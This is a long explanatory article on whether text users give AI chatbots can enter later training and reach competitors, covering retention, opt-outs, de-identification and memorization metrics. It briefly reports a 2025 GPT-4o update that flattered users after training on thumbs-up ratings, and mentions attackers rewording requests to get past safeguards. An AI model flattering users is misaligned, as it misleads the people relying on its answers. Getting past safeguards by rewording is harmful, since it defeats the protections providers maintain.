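# Can what users type into an AI model enter later training and reach competitors?

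## Where a user's words go when they use a model

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, and offer them through chat products, coding tools and programming interfaces. Users type in a lot of unpublished material, including source code, business plans and half-finished proofs. Providers usually keep these conversations for a time and, depending on the product and the user's settings, may train later models on them. The user's competitors can use those later models too, and some providers now do research that competes with their customers' own. Whether anything a user typed can reach a competitor is partly a technical question and partly a question of what providers will disclose.

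In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) raised the worry through three questions. If Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, happens to read a file containing one of his API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to a paid service, could someone else later ask a model for an API key and get his? If he brainstorms his company's plans with ChatGPT, could a competitor learn them six months later by asking what the company might do next? If ChatGPT helps him part of the way through a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award, could his work shape a later model that helps someone else finish first? He added the last question in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems and a mathematician who had used its tools on related work asked whether the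 company had trained on his drafts. Willison had once asked someone at OpenAI about the API key risk. That person called it the "regurgitation" problem and assured him that the company took great pains to prevent it, but would not describe how.

How training on a user's text could help a competitor depends on what the text contains. A secret key is useful to a stranger only if the model reproduces every character, but a paraphrase is enough to leak a business plan. Training on a partial proof could help a rival even if the later model never repeats a sentence of it, by making that model slightly better at that kind of argument.

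### Weights and the stages of training

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the network's processing units, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then computes an error, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "right" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61, compared with about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The program works out which small change to each weight would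 lower the error, makes those changes, and moves on to more text.

OpenAI concludes on the same page that its models keep no copies of their training data. That is reasonable as an account of the mechanism, since training adjusts the numbers in a model and doesn't store documents. But a model may still reproduce a passage, because many small adjustments can together make it likely to produce the same sentence. OpenAI removes duplicate content from its training data to reduce the risk of repetition.

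The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has a broad grasp of language and facts but is not yet a good assistant. Much of the training data comes from the public internet. OpenAI also lists information from its users as a source for developing its models, but does not specify the stage at which it is used. A single conversation included in pretraining might amount to a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) among trillions.

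Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For an assistant, this dataset typically consists of prompts paired with good replies, and training adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely. A user's words can form one half of a pair while someone else writes the other. Willison (2023), in *It’s infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, found an early documented case in OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI took prompts that customers had submitted, removed personal details, and had human labelers write model answers to them. The labelers also ranked several of the model's outputs, and the next method uses such rankings.

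In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a score for it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training for a higher average score therefore yields a model that makes a suggestion only when the user has a better than one-in-four chance of accepting it. (Cursor's real formula is more complicated.) The user supplies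 the code the model responds to and the decision to accept or reject its suggestion, but the text that training makes more or less likely is the model's own.

### Why answering a prompt leaves the weights unchanged

When someone sends a prompt, the provider's computers turn it into tokens and run those through the network to get probabilities for the next token. They pick one, append it to the text, and repeat until the reply is complete. This process, called inference, reads the model's weights but doesn't change them. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares the model to a stateless function, because nothing carries over between calls. A chatbot seems to follow a conversation because the product sends the earlier turns back to the model with each new message. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who said that tens of thousands of identical servers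 all load one static file: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded." Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, likewise tells them that the models store no prompts or replies.

Pasting a secret into a chat does not change the model's weights, so someone who opens another chat five minutes later cannot get the secret from them. It can reach other users through the weights only if the provider trains the model further on the conversation, or on something derived from it, and then deploys the result.

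That round may come soon. Willison wrote in 2024 that a trained model might stay unchanged for months or even years, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most other providers release a new model every few months. But for Tab, they took only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extended the method to Cursor's coding agent. They collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, reduce them to reward signals, adjust all the weights, test the result for regressions and release it. This takes about five hours, so a user's reaction in the morning can affect the model that other people use that afternoon. Later training may therefore happen well before the next product generation, although frequent updating does not show that anyone's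 text survives in the weights.

### Context, memory, documents and logs

A user's words can persist in places other than the model's weights, and most of the leaks people commonly worry about would more likely come from one of those places.

A user's words go first into the context, the text in front of the model while it composes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the data the model was trained on. The standard limit was 200,000 tokens, roughly 150,000 words, in documentation for the Claude 4.6 generation. A coding agent also reads files and command output into the context, so it holds much more than the user typed and can include an API key by accident. Starting a new chat clears the context, but the product normally keeps the transcript.

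Memory features carry details from one chat to the next, and they are the main reason a chatbot can appear to have learned from its user. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote short notes during a conversation and inserted them into the context of later ones. A year later OpenAI added a background process that keeps a running summary of past chats, and it announced a more capable version in *Dreaming*. These features add text to the model's context without changing the model. Memories belong to one account, so a competitor who asks about the user's company from another account does not receive them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it. Memories can also become training material, because on personal accounts OpenAI may use them, as well as chats, to improve its models unless the user has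 switched that off.

Many products also let the model search documents, a technique known as retrieval. Software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The passages may come from a company's files, a connected mailbox or the open web, and who can benefit depends on who has access to the source. If an employee has posted the company's plans on a public page, a competitor's chatbot may find them through a web search, and the answer will look the same as if the model had learned them in training.

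Logs are the provider's records of what passed through its service. Under its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic keeps consumer chats for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training on them, and leaves deleted conversations out of future training. Business customers can often negotiate shorter retention, though Anthropic requires organizations with a zero-retention arrangement to turn retention on before they can use designated models. Microsoft's abuse-detection system can set aside samples of prompts and replies for the company's employees to review, unless the customer has approval to opt out.

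Logs can leak even if a provider never trains on them. In 2023, a fault let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Logs are also the source of training data if a provider trains on chats. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations, so a stored conversation may later influence the model's weights.

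### Looking up a chat and training on it

People who suspect a provider of having used their work tend to conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. One is that a model or an employee looked up the chat, in the logs or through a search tool, while working on something else. The other is that training on the chat changed the model.

OpenAI distinguished between accessing a user's data and training on it in its account of the mathematical result that prompted Willison's third question. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It adds that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of OpenAI's products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that the company could not rule this out. (De-identification removes names and other details that link a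 conversation to a person.) A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said that one mathematician's last two months of Codex prompts could not have had any influence, even through training.

When a person or program looks up a record, a well-run system logs which record was opened and when. An investigator could check these access logs, the list of tools available to the model, and the transcript of what it read. ChatGPT gives users a small part of this evidence in a "Sources" panel, which can show which past chat or file contributed to a reply, though OpenAI warns that the panel may not show everything.

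A model could draw on a user's chat that it was trained on months earlier, and the transcript of its work would show no access to user data. To establish that the chat was used in training, an investigator needs the datasets and the dates of the training runs. Finding out how the chat affected the model also requires a comparison with a model trained without it, or an experiment that approximates that comparison. An honest assurance that nobody looked up user data therefore doesn't settle whether the model was trained on it.

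### What outsiders can see of a closed model

Most of the leading commercial models are closed. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model, read its replies, compare its versions, and read whatever policies and technical summaries the provider publishes. They cannot download the weights or search the training data. They also cannot see the provider's record of which data entered which training run and when, or the filters applied to conversations before training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the rest stays hidden unless the developer also publishes the training data. Willison noted in 2023 that he could say exactly what had gone into RedPajama, a public training set, but for the big closed models he had only loose details scattered across blog posts and papers.

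Companies have disclosed more since then, but this has not changed much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. A customer can learn from it that OpenAI trains on user information, but not whether it trained on a particular conversation. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold details to protect trade secrets. Publishing conversations for inspection would also expose the people who were worried about exposure. Models that a company runs only internally, such as the one that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, are even harder to examine because outsiders cannot prompt them.

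For a closed model, then, Willison's worries come down to four questions that need separate answers:

1. Was the text used in training?
2. Did it change the model, compared with the same model trained without it?
3. Can anyone else benefit from that change, whether by getting the words back out or by getting better answers?
4. Can the user, the provider or an independent examiner show any of this?

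A provider may train on a conversation without any measurable effect, and even a measurable effect may be of no use to a competitor, so each question needs its own answer. Finding out whether providers train on conversations starts with the logs and the terms under which providers may use them.

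## Which conversations providers train on, and how they use them

Whether a provider may train on a conversation depends mostly on the kind of account. On personal ChatGPT plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default, and while it is on, OpenAI may train on what the user types and uploads. An engineer who pastes a file into her own account with this setting on has therefore allowed OpenAI to train on it, perhaps without noticing. If she pastes the file into her employer's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace instead, OpenAI trains on it only if her employer has opted in. The same rule applies to other business workspaces and to the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models.

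Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It trains on consumer chats with Claude if the user allows it, while its *API and data retention* rules out training on API customers' stored data without their express permission. When a user turns off Google's Keep Activity setting, Google does not train its models on their future Gemini chats unless they send feedback, according to a passage of Google's privacy notice quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Google also treats paying and non-paying developers differently. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let human reviewers read and annotate what developers send through the unpaid service, and warn developers not to submit confidential information. A start-up that tests a product idea on the free tier is in much the same position as a consumer.

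The retention periods in the table come from OpenAI's help page on consumer data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and a summary of Google's rules by the technology site Notebookcheck.

| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts and API | How to opt out | Retention of personal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains only if the organization opts in | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" (new conversations only), or use Temporary Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days |
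| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it | Trains only with express permission | Turn off the model improvement setting (earlier chats too), or use Incognito | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Trains while Keep Activity is on | Reviewers may read unpaid API traffic to improve products | Turn off Keep Activity (future chats) | User can set deletion after 3 to 36 months or never; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |

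According to two academic studies, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also train on consumer chats by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each company, they started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to the documents covering the chatbot, and opened an account to collect the policies shown at sign-up and in the settings. They then coded the provisions by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

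All six developers appeared to train on chats by default. Some gave users no way to opt out, and some kept chats indefinitely. The material they might train on included uploaded files and health information, and four of the six appeared to include children's chats. OpenAI had spread its rules over at least six documents. "By default" only roughly describes Anthropic's current practice, since it asks new users to choose at sign-up whether to allow training, and in 2025 it required existing users to choose before they could continue using Claude.

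Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined policies, help pages and screens collected in February 2026 for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. He too found that every provider trains on consumer chats by default. Both studies describe what companies reserve the right to do, and Christakis says he did not audit what happens inside their systems. A provider may use much less than its terms allow, and reading its policies can't establish whether it keeps to those terms.

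### What an opt-out leaves open

If a user who has turned training off gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A complaint about the formatting of the fortieth message can therefore make a business plan in the second available for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule. When a user gives feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID, and may train on it. Christakis recommends that providers stop letting a feedback click override an account-level choice. That seems right, since a person who reports a bad answer is unlikely to be thinking about the rest of the conversation.

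Safety work gives providers another reason to use chats from people who have opted out. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects misuse. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI makes an exception for Trusted Access, a set of programs for more sensitive work. During sessions in one of them, Daybreak, OpenAI may use content from a personal account to improve its models even if the user has turned the general setting off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. But a security researcher with an undisclosed software flaw might well use such a program and have good reason to keep the details private.

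An opt-out can also come too late to keep a conversation out of training. OpenAI applies it only to new conversations, so earlier ones remain available for training. Anthropic excludes earlier chats as well as new ones from future training, but it does not remove earlier chats from training runs in progress or from trained models.

Some products have settings of their own. Codex has an "Include environments" control, which determines whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's programming environment. Turning off the main ChatGPT setting does not change it. Voice mode also has a separate control. Anthropic excludes from its training data the raw content that Claude reads through connectors, such as a linked Google Drive, but includes anything the user copies from there into the chat.

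Even a complete opt-out from training may still allow other uses, because "improve our services" covers more than "train". A provider can improve a product without changing a model's weights by counting which tasks customers attempt, turning difficult requests into test questions, or noticing that many chemists have started asking about one process and building a tool for them. The purposes OpenAI lists for data that API customers agree to share include identifying usage patterns, measuring model quality, and informing later evaluation and training. In the May 2026 version of its Gemini privacy hub, Google warns that the activity settings do not control how it processes chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

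This kind of analysis could matter more than training to a company that sees its provider as a possible competitor. A product manager at the provider could act within a week on a report about what customers are building, without waiting for a new model. Christakis proposes separate controls for analytics, safety and training, which would at least let users refuse one without guessing about the others.

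### How long chats last and who reads them

Deleting a chat does not always delete every copy. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and cut their link to the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. The first exception matters most for training, because de-identifying a chat is one of the steps in preparing it for training. According to Google's privacy hub, as quoted by Notebookcheck, Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

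The legal exception applied in 2025, during the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. A court ordered the company to retain consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that obligation ended on September 26, 2025, though the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep some user data from April to September. In November, National Law Review's *Your ChatGPT Chats Are About to Become Evidence* (2025) reported, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations. OpenAI objected publicly in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The dispute was about evidence and gave OpenAI no new permission to train on user data, but it showed that a court can override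 a provider's deletion schedule.

Providers usually keep business customers' data for shorter periods, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard for API inputs and outputs, but up to two years for flagged content and five for anything an employee submits with a rating. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to its documentation as quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*.

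Anthropic requires conversations with its most capable models to be retained for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when an attacker keeps rewording a request until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Some organizations qualify to keep the safety data in their own storage instead.

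Consumer chats have more readers. All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to have people read conversations, but he found that only Gemini warned users about this in the interface. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a Gemini message that began "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI" and advised users not to enter anything they would not want reviewed. OpenAI gives similar advice near the end of a help page.

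*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a September article on the news site 404 Media, used leaked internal documents to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached. The contractors rate and criticise the replies, and the documents show them training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself in human terms. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, although those who work on personalization may see some of it.

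OpenAI allows its staff and contractors to view user content for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these. OpenAI binds contractors to confidentiality and logs their access, which should deter misuse. But a contractor who knows the industry could understand and remember a trade secret after reading it once, even if no model is trained on it.

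### From the chat log to a training set

Before a conversation can affect a model, the provider has to select it, clean it and turn it into a training example. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT trained partly on customers' prompts, describes the early steps in unusual detail. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one customer. They put each customer's prompts entirely in either the training data or the test data, and filtered personal information out of the training data. About 13,000 prompts went into supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 into training on rankings and 31,000 into reinforcement learning. Labelers wrote some of the prompts in the first two sets, and customers supplied all of the third.

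Those are small numbers beside ChatGPT's present traffic, and most conversations probably never reach a human reviewer. If 500 contractors each read 200 conversations a day, they would read 100,000 in total, or one for every 9,000 of the more than 900 million users Cox mentions. But automated selection doesn't have this limit, and it is unlikely to be random. A conversation in which the user asks a hard technical question and confirms the answer is more useful for training than a request for a birthday poem. If providers select for such conversations, specialists' conversations are more likely to be used than the average chat.

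Suppose an engineer named Marta Lind, at a small firm called Halden Coatings, pastes a confidential recipe into her personal ChatGPT account. The resin has to cool to 62 °C before the zinc oxide goes in. The zinc oxide has to be added in two portions, ten minutes apart, because a single portion makes the finished film crack. She asks whether she can shorten the wait between portions, and ChatGPT suggests six minutes with slower stirring. The next day she reports that six minutes works and gives the reply a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if she had opted out.

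The next step is filtering, where OpenAI says it removes spam and hate speech from web pages, and duplicates from its training data more generally. None of these filters would remove Marta's recipe, because it is clean, useful text that appears nowhere else.

De-identification would change it a little. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes an automatic step that unlinks chats from the user's ID, followed by tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI has published one of its own tools, Privacy Filter, a small model that labels each token of a text and masks passages in eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. The filter would replace Marta's name with a placeholder. The categories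 do not include company names, so "Halden Coatings" could well remain, and they do not cover temperatures or the order of mixing.

OpenAI's own demonstration, which uses an email about a product launch, has the same gap. Masking removes the names, launch date, file number and contact details, but a reader can still see that the company is planning a launch and has revised its timeline for the second quarter. API keys are within the filter's scope, but business plans and half-finished proofs mostly aren't. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data had helped its models, and that data would presumably still have contained the mathematics.

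The filter also makes mistakes. On a standard benchmark, it found 98.04% of the personal details, and 94.04% of what it masked was personal. It can do much worse on unfamiliar material. On one specialised task, its combined score on these two measures rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it on examples from that field. OpenAI warns that the tool does not make text anonymous and can miss uncommon identifiers. A recipe that only one firm uses may identify that firm to a competitor even with every name removed.

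### What becomes of the recipe

The simplest use is to train on the unchanged transcript, much as pretraining treats a web page. The model learns to predict Marta's words as well as the assistant's, and training makes "62 °C" more likely after the words that preceded it. The training text includes everything the filter didn't remove, such as her phrasing, the figures and the reason for adding the zinc oxide in two portions. OpenAI confirms that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, and Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. Neither company says on its help pages whether it trains on whole transcripts, so this use is possible but unconfirmed.

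A provider could instead keep the question and discard the old reply. OpenAI did this with some of its customers' prompts for InstructGPT, and labelers wrote new answers. A stronger model could now write them. In this kind of fine-tuning, developers commonly compute the error only on the answer, so training does not directly push the model to reproduce what the user typed. But a good answer to Marta's question would probably mention the 62 °C and the two portions, since the advice depends on them. The model would then learn to produce text that contains much of her recipe, though not in her wording.

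The documented case is from 2022, and OpenAI has not published a comparable account of how it handles ChatGPT conversations today. The contractors Cox describes rate and criticise replies, which fits the next use more closely.

Ratings and rankings can train a reward model, a separate model that gives a reply a score for quality. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *a* the reply the labeler preferred and *b* the other one. If *r* is the reward model's score, the error for the pair is

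−log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that *a* is better. If the reward model gives *a* a score of 1.2 and *b* a score of 0.2, that probability is about 0.73 and the error about 0.31. With the scores the other way round the error is about 1.31, and training pushes them apart in the right direction. Developers then train the chat model to write replies that earn high scores.

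Marta's recipe is part of *x*, so the reward model receives it in full. The chat model receives only a number from the reward model, but training on that number can still teach it part of her idea. Suppose reviewers consistently prefer replies that add the zinc oxide in stages, because Marta's account persuades them that this is correct. The reward model may learn to score such replies higher on similar questions, and the chat model will then learn to give them. The effect of one conversation among many thousands would probably be tiny.

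Users' combined ratings can substantially change how a model treats everyone, including people who never rated anything. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had trained the update using an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update changed the model's manner, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it also passed on users' information.

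Cursor also trains on users' reactions, specifically whether programmers accept a code suggestion. The model writes the text that gets rewarded, but that text continues the programmer's code. It may repeat a function name or complete an unusual algorithm that she had half written, so it can contain her idea.

Conversations could also supply tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer would take Marta's question, remove the rest of the chat, have the model attempt it many times, and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, but no program can tell whether a film of resin will crack. Marta, however, has run the experiment, so her message that six minutes works could become the answer key. Training would then reward the model for arriving at her result in its own words. Of all the uses, this one might pass on the most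 valuable part of the conversation, because it would select for the finding she paid to obtain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages do not list this use. Cursor's training resembles it in that users' responses decide what the model learns to do.

If the provider trains a classifier on the recipe, a competitor could learn very little of it. A classifier sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It may need the whole conversation as input, and training on it may change the classifier's weights slightly, but a competitor who could query the classifier would get only a category or a score. Anthropic confirms that it may train models for its Safeguards team on flagged conversations. A recipe for a pesticide or a propellant could easily trigger a flag, though a recipe for paint rarely would. Opting out of training would not stop Anthropic from using a flagged conversation to train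 these models.

Rewriting is harder to assess. A provider can ask a model to turn a conversation into synthetic data, which is new text generated for training. Marta's chat might become an exercise about an unnamed manufacturer whose coating cracks when workers add a powder all at once. OpenAI confirms that it increasingly trains on synthetic data and that it may use "information and our models" to generate it, but it does not specify whether that information includes users' conversations. This use of Marta's chat is therefore possible but unconfirmed. OpenAI also says that synthetic data may help protect privacy. It can, particularly if the generator changes the figures as well as the names.

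But an exercise is worth generating only if it keeps something instructive, and the instructive part of this recipe is also the secret. A generator might produce fifty versions with different materials and temperatures that all teach that adding the powder in stages prevents cracking. Software that removes duplicates by comparing wording could miss the repetition, and Marta could search all fifty versions without finding any of her own sentences.

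## What it can mean to say a closed model learned something

Suppose a year after Marta Lind pastes her recipe into ChatGPT, a chemist at a rival firm asks a newer model how to stop a zinc oxide film from cracking. The model generates instructions to let the resin cool to 62 °C and add the powder in two portions, ten minutes apart. Marta would say that the model had learned her recipe. She could mean at least six things, and the provider could truthfully deny some of them while others were true. The table lists them from the easiest to specify to the hardest.

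| What "learned" could mean | In Marta's case | Who could test it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: the text was in the training data | Her chat was in a training set | The provider, from its training records |
| Counterfactual influence: the model differs because of the text | The model predicts her recipe better than it would have without her chat | The provider, if the training run was short; otherwise nobody at reasonable cost |
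| Verbatim output | Given her opening words, the model continues in her exact words | Any user who has the text |
| Restated content | The model gives 62 °C and ten minutes in other words | Any user can see the answer, but tracing it to her chat takes the provider |
| Use of the method without citing it | The model recommends cooling and staged addition for a different coating | Nobody at reasonable cost, for a single chat |
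| Collective effect | Chats from hundreds of chemists make the model better at coatings | The provider, by training with and without the whole group |

### Membership and influence

A provider that still has its training data can search it for Marta's chat, but the search needs a rule for when two texts count as the same. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on that rule. Developers mostly look for shared *n*-grams, runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Under the paper's definition, a text is a member of the training data if it shares at least one *n*-gram with any training document. If *n* is the length of the whole text, only an exact copy counts. Meta looked for runs of eight tokens when it checked Llama 3's training data for overlap with test questions.

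If a privacy filter has replaced Marta's name with a placeholder, an exact search of the training data for her original message finds nothing, but a search for runs of eight tokens from it still finds the recipe. Both searches may miss a synthetic exercise based on her chat. Whether her chat was "in the training data" therefore depends partly on the definition. The provider can give a useful answer only if its records show which conversations each synthetic text came from. Marta can't search the data, so she has to infer from the model's responses whether her chat was included.

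Even if the provider finds the chat in a training set, only a comparison with the same model trained without it can show whether it had any effect. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score:

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∉ *S*].

*x* is the text, and *S* is a random selection of documents from the full training set. *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*S*) is the model produced by training on *S*. *M* measures how well that model does on *x*. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is the average over many random selections and training runs, since two runs can differ by chance. The vertical bar means "given that", ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". The score is therefore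 the average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*, minus that of models trained without it. If models trained with Marta's chat predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 55%, the score is 0.15.

To estimate such scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. A recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles had one of the high scores, 0.58, which means that models trained on it predicted 58 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models not trained on it. Two news items about stock options, written from the same template with different company names and figures, scored only about 0.04, because the training data contained so many similar items that leaving one out hardly mattered. The models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual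 for large models, so the size of these scores may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

Marta's chat could be in the training data without influencing the model, for the same reason as the stock options items. If a colleague had pasted the same recipe into his own account and the provider had trained on both chats, removing just one of them might change almost nothing in the model.

Researchers at Google were able to train 400 models of about 112 million weights each, but no provider is likely to repeat months of pretraining on tens of thousands of chips to settle a question about one chat. If Marta's chat entered only in a short round of fine-tuning, however, the provider could start from the model saved before that round and repeat the round several times with the chat and several times without it.

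### Reproducing the words or the content

A text can measurably change a model's weights without the model being able to reproduce it, as with Marta's chat. At 70% accuracy, the model's most likely next token is wrong about 15 times in a 50-token passage. If the software always picks the most likely token, the output departs from Marta's wording at the first error and probably never returns to it.

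Researchers usually test recitation by splitting a training text in two, giving the model the first part and checking whether it continues with the second. In the common version of the test, the software always picks the most likely token, so the result is either yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can mislead. The open-weight model Pythia 12B matched one training text for 36 tokens, but the correct next token was the second most likely, so the test recorded a failure. Chatbots commonly choose at random among the likely tokens. With this sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens of the second part correctly, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

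Hayes and colleagues therefore measure extraction by the number of attempts it takes. If *p* is the probability that one attempt produces the text, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The text appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

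*p* is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token in turn, so it falls quickly as the text gets longer. If every token in a 50-token recipe has a probability of 0.9, *p* is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce the recipe. At 0.7 per token, *p* is about one in 56 million.

Any user who has the text can run this test. Marta can type in her first sentence and see how the model continues, as often as her usage limits allow, though each attempt puts part of the recipe back into the provider's logs. The provider can compute *p* in a single pass because it can read the token probabilities. If Marta's attempts fail, a different prompt might work, or the product may be blocking an answer the model would otherwise give. The test also starts from her own words, which a competitor wouldn't normally have.

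The competitor doesn't need her exact wording. A paraphrase would serve him just as well, such as "Bring the resin down to about 144 °F, then feed in the zinc oxide in two halves with a ten-minute pause". Hayes and colleagues extend their definition to near matches by accepting any output within a set distance of the original, which could be measured as the number of tokens that differ. This measure would accept a version with a missing comma but miss the paraphrase. It would also accept a version with 82 °C in place of 62 °C, which would be useless to him even though it is almost identical to the original.

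Testing for content requires asking about the facts. Marta could ask the question about cracking in fifty different ways and count the answers that give both the temperature and the wait. If both figures appear in 30% of answers from models trained with her chat and in 5% from models trained without it, the models learned something from her chat. If they appear in 30% of answers from both, the knowledge came from somewhere else. Marta sees 30% in either case, and she can't tell which is true because she has no access to the same model trained without her chat.

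### Using the method, and learning from many users at once

The rival chemist might instead ask about titanium dioxide in a different resin, for which 62 °C would be wrong. If the model recommends cooling the resin first and adding the powder in stages, training on Marta's chat may have made that advice more likely, although nothing in the answer resembles her text. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a definition of this with what they call counterfactual influence, which keeps the comparison between models but measures performance on a second text, *x*′:

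infl(*x* → *x*′) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*′) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*′) | *x* ∉ *S*].

Marta's chat is still *x*, and *x*′ could be the question about titanium dioxide with a good answer. How well a model predicts the tokens of one particular answer is a poor measure of whether it uses a method, so *M* would need to score whether the model's advice includes staged addition.

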